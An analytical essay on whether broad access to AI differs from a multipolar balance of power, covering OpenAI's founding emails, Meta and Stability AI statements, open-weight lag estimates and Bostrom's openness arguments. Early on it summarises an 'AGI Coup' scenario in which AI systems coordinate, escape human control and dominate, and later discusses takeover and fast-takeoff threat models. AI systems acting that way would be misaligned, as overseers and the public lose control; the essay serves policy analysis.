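| The Wild Frontier | Decentralised | States, companies, criminals and perhaps individuals | Many actors, with states weaker than before |
| The New '90s | Centralised | Anyone the United States admits | The United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralised | Widespread use in China and growing use abroad | China leads and the United States retreats |
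| The AGI Coup | Centralised | Companies and armies that rush to deploy it | A coalition of AI systems |

Cold War 2 and the Wild Frontier are in the same row of the report's framework, and both have more than one centre of power, but access to AGI is very different in the two. In Cold War 2, development stays so expensive that only large companies and states can afford it. In the Wild Frontier, advanced chips are widely available, and powerful models spread because developers publish them, others steal them or development is cheap. Knowing that development is "decentralised" therefore isn't enough to tell whether a small company could build an AGI or would have to get one from the US or Chinese government.

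The centralised futures also differ in who uses AI. In the New '90s, AI is better at attacking computer systems than at defending them, so the US government takes direct control and decides not to spread the technology widely. Large and small companies can still build on the country's data centres, but the United States decides who has access to the most advanced AGI. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains influence by spreading AI through its own society and offering surveillance technology and shared compute to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, so more people use AI, on China's terms.

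In the AGI Coup scenario, counting developers gives the wrong number of poles. A few well-funded companies compete to build AGI, but their systems then coordinate with one another, escape human control and become the dominant actor. Pavel and colleagues put this scenario in the one-actor row, which fits the outcome but not the race that led to it.

The framework can still serve its purpose of helping American policymakers think about extreme possibilities. Pavel and colleagues don't present the futures as forecasts, and they say that the two axes affect each other. For instance, cheaper training would let more actors build AGI and make it harder for any one country to dominate. But their scale of centralisation covers both the number of leading developers and how widely the ability to develop AGI has spread, and it doesn't separately account for people who only use AGI.

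*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four scenarios that differ mainly in who controls or restrains AI development. In one, the world agrees to halt dangerous AI work. In another, a US national project leads to American dominance. In the "light-touch" scenario, private companies develop AI with little government interference. In the last, countries keep AI at safe levels by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Each scenario leaves much of the access question open. The American project could reserve its system for officials or sell it to the public worldwide, and the United States would be dominant either way. Countries in the sabotage scenario could likewise let everyone use the weaker models they still allowed, or reserve them for the state.

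## Why the two ideas are run together

People in the AI industry treated access and power as one subject long before these scenarios appeared. OpenAI's founders did so in 2015, and the heads of OpenAI and Meta still do. Sometimes they argue that broad access will stop anyone from dominating, a causal claim that may be true. At other times they move from one idea to the other without an argument, usually because the same word fits both.

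### OpenAI's founding statements

Sam Altman was at first concerned with who would build advanced AI. In May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

A month later Altman proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he equated with "the distributed version of the future". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what to do when it wasn't obvious what was good for the world. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reports that Musk agreed to every point. The proposal was only a sketch in a private email, but it already used the word "distributed"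 for a future in which a great many people would benefit from AI while one foundation owned it and five people decided the unclear cases.

On 8 December, three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of its opening statement. Conn (2015) reproduced the final text in *OpenAI Announced*.

| Version | On spreading AI | On concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | Its power should not be "overly concentrated" |
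| Altman's draft | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | It should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" |
| Published text | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | No separate statement |

"Evenly" may preserve some of the second idea, since AI isn't evenly distributed if one owner has most of it. But the word could also mean that everyone gets the same service from the same supplier.

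Altman explained the reasoning in an interview with Backchannel magazine. *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit*, techyes' copy of The Verge's report on the launch, quotes him as saying that humanity can contain a villain like Dr. Evil because most people are good and can act together. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, and feared a single AI with nothing to counteract it. Elektor Magazine prints this remark after one in which Musk hoped AI would develop as an extension of people.

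Here the argument moves from wide use of AI to a balance among AIs. If each person's AI is an extension of that person, a billion users have a billion separate agents, and the well-meaning majority can restrain the rest. But AIs can balance each other as people do only if they answer to different owners and none is far stronger than the others. A billion accounts on one company's model would fail the first condition, because the company could change or switch off every user's AI at once.

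In 2015 OpenAI had a plausible way to meet both conditions. It encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code and promised to share any patents, so that other people could build AIs of their own. Altman was therefore making a causal argument, in which open research produces many developers and many developers produce many AIs. (Whether those AIs would in fact balance one another is a further question.)

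Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, came close to stating the second condition in March 2016. A Wired fact checker had asked whether OpenAI thought the best protection was to get the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible. Brockman proposed to answer that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, adding that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. The question was about how many people would have the AI, but his answer depended on the agents being about equally capable.

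In a single answer in Altman's (2016) interview *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Musk moved from control of AI to its availability. He first defined the democratisation of AI as meaning that "no one company or small set of individuals has control" of it, but by the end he wanted to "make it widely available". He worried that a dictator or an intelligence agency might steal a single, incredibly powerful AI. Making AI widely available would help with this if people received the technology itself, but if they used it through a hosted service, a thief would need to break into only one place.

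By 2023 Musk was talking about how many companies develop powerful AI. When he founded his own AI company, xAI, he said he didn't want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI", according to Fortune (2023). A second company with an equally strong model would have addressed this concern even if it had no customers.

### Sharing the fruits but not the science

OpenAI's leaders privately qualified their commitment to openness about three weeks after the launch. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a blog post titled "Should AI Be Open?" and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

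Sutskever summarised the post as warning that, if takeoff is sudden and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything OpenAI does would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind before anyone had time to react. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

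The "fruits" could be medicines, money or a free chatbot, and one AI could supply them all. Sutskever's position removed the first step of Altman's argument, since people who receive only the fruits can't use them to build a rival. Brockman still used the argument. In the same email about the Wired article, he wrote that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology while giving away all the benefits of its research, and then relied on many agents of similar capability to keep bad actors in check. If OpenAI held back the technology that mattered most, those agents would have had to come from elsewhere.

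By July 2017 Sutskever was advising OpenAI by email to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to new chips. OpenAI (2024) published the email in December 2024, along with others that support its side of the dispute with Musk. A developer with an overwhelming advantage can still share the benefits of AI with everyone, but it can't also be one of many developers with about the same capabilities.

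OpenAI's founders distinguished between using AI and controlling it when their own positions were at stake. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. Their objection was to Musk's control, so it would have been just as strong if he had promised everyone free access.

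Musk later sued, claiming that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to make its technology public. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing Sutskever's explanation of "open" and pointing out that hundreds of millions of people used its free product every day, which it called "broad access to today's most powerful AI". That is a good defence if the promise was to share the benefits of AI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had brought about the many AIs Altman described in his interview.

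### Mostaque's case for open models

Emad Mostaque, who co-founded Stability AI and ran it until 2024, defended a kind of openness that does give people a system of their own. Anyone could download his company's best-known model, the image generator Stable Diffusion.

One of his reasons was a grievance against hosted access. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that OpenAI barred Ukrainians and Ukrainian content from its image generator DALL-E for six months, and that nobody knows why. If his account of this competitor is accurate, a single company withdrew a service from a whole country, which it couldn't have done to people who had their own copy of a model. Another reason was that outsiders can scrutinise and criticise a developer who works in the open, so there "shouldn't have to be a need for trust", as Fortune (2023) quotes him telling the BBC. He also made a political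 complaint in 2022, summarised by Antoine Buteau, about a small unelected entity controlling powerful AI.

Open weights address the first complaint directly and help with the second. They do much less about the third, because someone still has to decide which models to train and whether to publish them. At Stability AI, Mostaque himself held the most controlling shares, according to PYMNTS's *Stability AI CEO Resigns and Calls for ‘Transparent’ AI Governance*.

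When Stability AI's CEO resigned in March 2024, he wrote that it isn't possible to beat "centralized AI" with more "centralized AI". PYMNTS relays TechCrunch's view that he meant the ownership of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinmay Hegde, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’*, thought the real concern might be that their models are closed. The two readings call for different remedies, because a company can publish its model weights or keep them secret however widely its shares are held.

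### Concentration as the common opposite

People who want broad access to AI and people who want several poles both say they oppose concentration, but the word can refer to either use or supply. In a town with one bakery, everybody may eat bread every day while the baker alone sets the price, so the supply of bread is concentrated even though its use is not.

Altman describes two possible futures in the principles he wrote for OpenAI in April 2026. In one, a few companies hold power by "using and controlling superintelligence". In the other, people hold it "in a decentralized way". He prefers the second and says OpenAI's goal is therefore to put truly general AI into as many hands as possible. That goal gives people use of the technology, but not the control that the companies have in the first future.

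Altman also wants democratic decisions about AI, which partly fills the gap, but this is easy to miss. Euronews (2026) summarised his plan as giving everyone access and resisting the idea that AI could consolidate power, and a reader could easily take the first as the means to the second.

Altman and Pachocki (2026) argue the same way in *Built for broad benefit*, where they promise to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". They write that concentrated power has made societies fragile and that widely shared power makes them resilient, then continue, "That is why access matters." This conclusion needs a premise they don't give, that access to OpenAI's AGI would give people a share of power as well as help them. They do add that open ecosystems and public oversight matter for the same reason. They also say that many people, companies and countries should be able to "build, benefit, and hold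 power", which lists the aims separately.

In a July 2026 opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal, Mark Zuckerberg asked whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or "a tool that empowers everyone", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He leaves out the possibility that AI is centralised but unrestricted, with one company serving the whole world. Meta might be that company if it were very successful.

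### Decentralised users, developers and rulers

"Decentralised" causes similar trouble because it can describe access, power or production. ICTbusiness describes Zuckerberg as calling for "open, decentralised access" to superintelligence, while Altman applies the word to power. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reports OpenAI's promise of broad access alongside the growth of "decentralized rivals like Bittensor", a network that tries to spread out the production of AI. OpenAI's own production is highly centralised, but the headline presents the company as warning about what could happen without decentralisation.

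Writers can usually avoid the confusion by using a plainer phrase, such as "many people use it", "many organisations can build it" or "nobody can overrule the rest". Having to choose one keeps them from shifting between meanings. The Indian government's definition of democratisation avoids the confusion because it covers only making AI accessible, affordable and usable, not who will hold power.

### Two ways of having an AI

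"Having" an AI can mean subscribing to a service or controlling a system that nobody else can take away. The difference rarely matters in everyday speech, where people also say they "have" electricity without owning a power station.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay published in August 2026, Zuckerberg openly argues that broad access leads to a balance of power, so it would be wrong to accuse him of simply confusing the two. He writes that people's values conflict, and that a single superintelligence would have to favour some values over others, so it could never be benevolent to everyone. People and institutions with competing interests, however, check one another, so he concludes that the best path is to deliver superintelligence to everyone. He made the same argument in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), saying that putting the technology "in everybody's hands"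 is one way to achieve both empowerment and checks and balances.

His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He makes much the same argument about cybersecurity and business, but switches from "had" to "has access to" halfway through. He says one business that had superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if everyone has access to it, the whole economy benefits.

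The change of verb is harmless in disputes between customers. Two neighbours who quarrel over a fence and both use Meta's AI lawyer are evenly matched, whoever owns the servers. But if one of them sues Meta, his lawyer runs on the computers of the company he is suing. Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode in which Meta can't see a user's information. That would help in such a case, but Meta could still withdraw the lawyer or change how it works.

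People would also have different amounts of AI. Meta plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for extra compute, so an insurance company could buy far more compute for its lawyer than a policyholder could afford. Zuckerberg also wants the police and the military to keep an advantage over criminals through more compute and, in some cases, more advanced models. He proposes that developers give the government early versions of new models before training has finished. These precautions may be sensible, but they would leave the state well ahead of any individual, even though he says the balance should favour individuals.

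### One measure for two aims

Publishing a model's weights both widens access and gives people independent control, so its supporters have little reason to say which they want. A Chatham House article warns that systems built behind closed corporate doors would centralise control and could distribute AI's benefits unequally. These are separate harms, and the article recommends open-source AI for both. This doesn't confuse the two, since one measure can address both.

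*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) goes further and explains how restricted access could produce a dominant power. It argues that if regulation keeps models closed, only groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them will have the most powerful technology, and that those groups "could become more powerful than any state". The essay treats restricted access and dominance as separate steps and predicts that the first would lead to the second, so a critic would have to dispute that prediction.

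But the two aims favour different models. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta published the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and was distilled from the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to ICTbusiness. At two bytes each, the weights take up 60 gigabytes and fit on one H100 chip, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needs eleven. A small model like this suits people who want to run an AI without asking anyone's permission. A state or company that wants to compete with the leading developers would need the larger one, which hardly any private individual could run. Axios reports that Meta also planned to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, so the company may end up serving both groups, but with two different releases.

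### The commercial reason

A company that sells or gives away AI benefits from describing its customers as powerful. The description flatters them, answers critics who worry about monopoly, and commits the company only to finding more customers. In a July 2026 advertising campaign, Meta accused others of spreading fear and said it was "betting on people". In a post quoted in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote of giving "every person the tools" and of Meta's long-held belief in giving people power.

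The commercial version of the slip is clearest where he compares Meta with its competitors. He writes in the August essay that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, the balance of power will favour institutions. But if Meta's "beliefs and principles lead, then the balance of power will favor individuals". He may mean only that other companies should adopt Meta's principles. If he means that Meta should be ahead, he is describing one company's lead as a balance of power, and he doesn't explain why that lead would give power to Meta's users rather than Meta.

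Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's essay closely match Meta's interests. He wants faster approval for data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, continued export controls on chips, which hold back Meta's Chinese rivals, and legal protection for distillation, which lets Meta learn from the leading developers' models. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor, but readers can check the list against the essay. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the 6,500-word essay never mentions advertising, the business that pays for Meta's AI. These interests don't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong, but they do explain why a company might not be in a hurry to distinguish the number of people it serves from the number of organisations that could do without its services.

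Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* separates the two ideas in its reply to Zuckerberg. It supports his aim of expanding people's agency but argues that "access is not power", and that an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not amount to personal control over AI.

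## Whether broad access leads to a multipolar world

Many supporters of broad access know that it isn't the same thing as a multipolar world. They predict that the first will lead to the second. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), quotes Elon Musk's version of the idea: once everyone has AI powers, no person or small group can have "AI superpower". The prediction has four steps:

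1. Wide access gives many actors strong AI.
2. Those actors can turn it into independent power.
3. The leader can't pull away from them.
4. So nobody dominates.

If each of the first three steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all three is only about 51% (0.8³ = 0.512). The probability of a multipolar world could still be higher, because a few states might build equally strong AI and give nobody else access.

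### How far open models trail the frontier

Open-weight models are a better test of the first step than hosted services, which suppliers can withdraw. Researchers measure how far these models trail the frontier by their lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag.

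The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of its benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

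The average score gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months is probably at the low end. Epoch AI gives two more reasons to think so. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and the leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

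Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best models of February, a lag of four months.

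AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be unable to sustain a long plan. Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

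Later estimates vary. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied an Epoch AI index for cybersecurity to GLM-5.3, the next version. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had extended the trend in open models' lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. He didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. On that date, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that one leading open model was about three months behind and another about six.

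| Published | Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
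| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

The estimates use different methods, so it is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but all of them put it at months rather than years.

Most users would hardly notice a delay of a few months. According to @IT's Japanese news report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough for the job, and thinks open-weight models reached that point between April and July 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that GLM-5.3 and its rival Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic commercially successful.

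Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a 2025 result that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. It also reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. So the first step of the argument holds, at least for people who can run these models or pay someone to host them.

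### Turning a strong model into power

When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the company asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT, it then defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model without those restrictions. Having a strong model of its own let the company act without a supplier's permission.

Broad access to AI did not make Hugging Face a pole. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights could decide whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". The comparison fits because a yeoman could farm his own land without a lord's permission but still couldn't defy the king.

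Alexander also explains there why he now worries less about openness than he did in 2015. He had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. But progress turned out to depend on huge amounts of compute, and people with an open model can use it "but not improve upon it". That is a little too strong, since users can fine-tune a model and rival developers can study it, but very few of them could train its successor.

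Researchers face the same limit. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. Outside scientists can study published weights, but to work at the frontier they would also need the unpublished methods and the compute.

Compute is very unevenly distributed. If OpenAI and India's public computing programme ran the same model, OpenAI could run at least about 45 times as many copies. Those copies could do research, write software or look for weaknesses in other people's systems, so the two would be far from equal even with no lag between them.

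Bostrom argues that open algorithms would make computing power more important, so influence over AI would follow existing wealth and power more closely. Openness would tend to preserve existing poles rather than turn ordinary users into new ones. He thought openness would still prevent a monopoly, because computing power was fairly widely distributed and a single company was unlikely to get hold of most of it. By the end of 2025, five American companies together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. No company has a monopoly, but ownership is much more concentrated than his argument suggests.

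The leading developers are much closer to one another than to everyone else. Epoch AI's estimates for the five it follows, all American, give an effective number of controllers between about 3.9 and 4.6. The five are nearly equal because of their budgets and chip contracts, and they would remain so even if they all closed their products to the public tomorrow.

The second step therefore holds mainly for states and large firms, which have the compute, money and institutions to make use of an open model. A government with its own data centres can use one to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, which might make it a pole if it was already close to being one. A downloaded model gives most other people valuable independence, but not the ability to resist a government.

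### How openness affects a lead

Bostrom's paper contains the best-known case that openness narrows leads. He mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code and publishing algorithms and ideas while the research is still going on. Developers differ in their algorithms, compute and data. If they share their algorithms, they differ only in compute and data, so Bostrom expects more of them to come close to the state of the art. This makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI and a singleton less likely to form. He treats these as separate effects because a singleton could represent the wishes of a great many people. On balance he regards the closer race as a danger, since a developer without a lead can't pause to make its system safe.

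This reasoning doesn't apply to hosted access, because people who use a chatbot learn almost nothing about how to build one. Hosted access may even extend the supplier's lead, since subscriptions help pay for its next model and the supplier can learn from users' behaviour what to improve. Open weights fall between the two, because they reveal a model's design but not necessarily the data or methods behind it.

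Even full openness might help a small group gain complete dominance. Bostrom imagines a world with plenty of hardware where one last idea triggers a takeoff. If laboratories work in secret, each has to make all the earlier discoveries itself, which gives large laboratories a disproportionate advantage. If they share their work, each group's chance of having the last idea is roughly proportional to its size, so small groups have a better chance than they would under secrecy.

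Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and ten others have 10 each. If open research makes each laboratory's chance of winning proportional to its size, the large one has a 100/200 = 50% chance. If secrecy makes each chance proportional to the square of the laboratory's size, the large one has a 10,000/(10,000 + 10 × 100) chance, or about 91%. Openness gives the small laboratories a much better chance, but the outcome is still not multipolar, because whichever laboratory wins dominates the world.

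Whether this could happen depends on what limits progress, ideas or hardware. Bostrom thought the answer was unclear in 2017. Developers have since spent enormous sums on compute, which suggests that hardware matters a great deal, but a new algorithm that needed far less compute could still make hardware less important.

### What a lag of a few months means

If capability doubles every D months, an actor L months behind trails by a factor of 2^(L/D), which gives these gaps for lags of four and seven months:

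| Capability doubles every | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

So a constant lag in months can mean a rapidly growing gap in capability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on AI hacking, measures both the lag and the gap. It rates each model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take human experts. For models released since 2024, this length has doubled every 5.7 months. The open-weight GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind the leading models, so they could handle tasks about twice as long.

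The lag between models does not account for differences in computation or price. In the same summary, GPT-5.3 Codex's score rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers gave it a larger computation budget and reran its failed tasks. The extra computation made more difference than the lag between GLM-5 and the frontier. An actor with the older model and plenty of compute might therefore outperform a rival with the newer model and less compute. Price can have a similar effect. AISI estimates that an attack run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model got less far into the attack, and the saving helps only with tasks the cheaper model can do.

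The formula also doesn't measure what an extra doubling is worth. If both sides can already do a job, the better model may bring only a small saving. But if a bank's defences stop every model up to a certain level, a model just above that level gets in, even if its lead over the models that fail is tiny.

A leader could also start progressing faster than everyone else by using its own AI for research. Suppose the leader and a follower both double their capability every four months, and the follower is four months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. The leader then uses its new model to speed up its research, and its capability starts doubling every two months while the follower's still doubles every four. Over the next year the leader's capability doubles six times and the follower's three times, so the leader ends up 16 times as capable. The follower has then reached the level the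 leader was at eight months earlier. Since the lag has only grown from four months to eight, someone who looked only at release dates would underestimate the change.

### Models used before release

Estimates of the lag start from a closed model's release, but its developer can use the model before then. If the developer had the model for three months before releasing it, the four-month lag becomes seven months. At one doubling a month, that raises the gap from a factor of 16 to 128.

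Some models never reach the public. OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Epoch AI's data list a Google DeepMind mathematics system as unreleased, with no score. Other models go to a few partners first, as Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, did in April 2026. After gathering about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI called Mythos Preview a major advance in writing attacks that exploit software flaws. AISI reported some of the largest jumps it had ever seen from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its four-month result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

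Developers who follow the leader can match its models with far less computation. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months after xAI's closed Grok 4, scored slightly higher and took about 1/86 as much computation to train. The estimate of Grok 4's training computation is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about nine times as much as Kimi K2.5.

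Part of the saving may come from copying. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers made much of their progress by distilling American models, though several of these developers deny it. If the belief is right, the short lag depends partly on the leaders' decision to sell access to their best models. A leader that wanted to dominate could keep its best model to itself so that rivals couldn't distil it. The lags measured so far come from years when the leaders were competing for customers, so they are weak evidence of how long the lag would be if a leader stopped selling.

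### Alexander's objection to OpenAI

Alexander had criticized OpenAI's reasoning a few days after its launch in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which led Sutskever to explain in private what "open" meant. The post describes a hypothetical race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first and is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good's best hope is that the cleverest researchers will join him and give him a large lead. But if he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it, run it on his own supercomputer and win, so openness still produces a winner, the less careful competitor.

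Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. There would then be many AIs at about the same level, and the main worry would be who controlled them. He doubted that we live in that world. He argued that a sudden takeoff would leave so little time between the first useful AI and an uncontrollable one that giving everybody their own would be pointless. People also only "have" an AI if it does what they want, which nobody knew how to guarantee.

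He also doubted that openness would help stop a company from using AI to overpower the government. In a slow takeoff, the government would notice the company's growing power and step in well before the company could challenge it, so openness would be unnecessary. If the company's AI became stronger than the American military before the government could respond, that would be a fast takeoff, in which he thought sharing wouldn't help.

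This is a strong argument against relying on openness to restrain companies, but it leaves out the government's own power. A state that breaks up every dangerous company may end up as the only pole. Citizens and other countries would then have good reason to want AI that the state couldn't take away, even in a slow takeoff. Alexander's argument is also weaker in the middle case, where a takeoff lasts a year or two, officials react late and a four-month lag matters a great deal but doesn't decide everything.

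*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* replies to him that a fast takeoff is unlikely because an AI needs time to gain knowledge by interacting with the world. It adds that an early human-level AI would use so many resources that governments could find and stop one built in secret. Both constraints would make it harder for a leader to get far ahead. Neither depends on broad access. Inspectors, for example, can look for a large data centre whether or not the public uses the model inside it.

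### Whether near-equals keep one another in check

Even if many actors have AI of nearly the same strength, one of them could still dominate, because a small lead could be enough. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a rival that starts its takeoff 120 days later and needs 10 days to prepare a defence survives only if the attack takes at least 130 days, so an attack that took a month would easily succeed.

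This calculation shows that how closely a rival must follow the leader to prevent a takeover depends on what the takeover requires. Four months behind could be close enough if a takeover needed years of factory building and diplomacy, but much too far if the leader only had to disable a few data centres. The calculation doesn't show that a four-month lead brings domination, because the leader might not want to attack or might fear nuclear retaliation.

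Bostrom gives a different reason for doubt. Many AIs of similar strength may restrain one another only if people control them, and having many AIs doesn't ensure that control. If developers build on the same published code, their systems may also share the same flaw. For example, if fifty ministries run the same open-weight model, an attacker who finds a way to take it over could gain control of all their systems at once, even though the ministries may look independent. So openness can raise the number of developers while making their AIs more alike, and Bostrom calls its net effect on diversity ambiguous.

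He also considers a world where many AIs with different goals compete for human customers, as companies do. He points out that companies compete peacefully because a state enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a strong power, and their safety would depend on picking the winning side.

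Broad access therefore raises the chance of a multipolar world under fairly demanding conditions. The access has to include open weights, and preferably open research. Several states or firms need enough compute to build on what they download, and the takeoff has to be slow enough that a lag of months isn't decisive. If those conditions hold, openness could help a second or third power remain competitive. Hosted access alone probably does little to increase the number of poles, and might reduce it by strengthening the leading supplier.

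### How rivalry changes access

A multipolar world can also lead to broad access, because rivals have reasons to give AI away. According to RedMonk's analysis in @IT, Nvidia publishes models to sell more chips, while Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract customers to their cloud services. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and treats open weights as a way to do so. It supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion.

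Competition also lowers prices. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the two American companies released open models for businesses to run on their own servers. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices, and MiniMax claimed a 70% reduction in cost.

Broad access may therefore exist alongside several strong competitors because competition between them produced it. If so, crediting the access with preventing domination reverses cause and effect. If one competitor won outright, it would have less reason to publish its models or keep them cheap, and access might shrink just when people needed it to limit the winner's power.

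Rivalry between states can also narrow access. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American firms' use of Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to @IT. Later that year, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting out computing capacity to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI delayed its releases as a result, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. American developers also made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware guesses that the lag of Chinese models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months.

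These measures are aimed at China, but they also affect users far beyond it. RedMonk finds that nearly all the largest and best open-weight models are Chinese. If Zhipu AI's next GLM model is late, a hospital in Nairobi that runs GLM on its own server also has to wait. If Chinese developers respond by keeping their best models for themselves, there could still be two poles while access to open models declined everywhere else.

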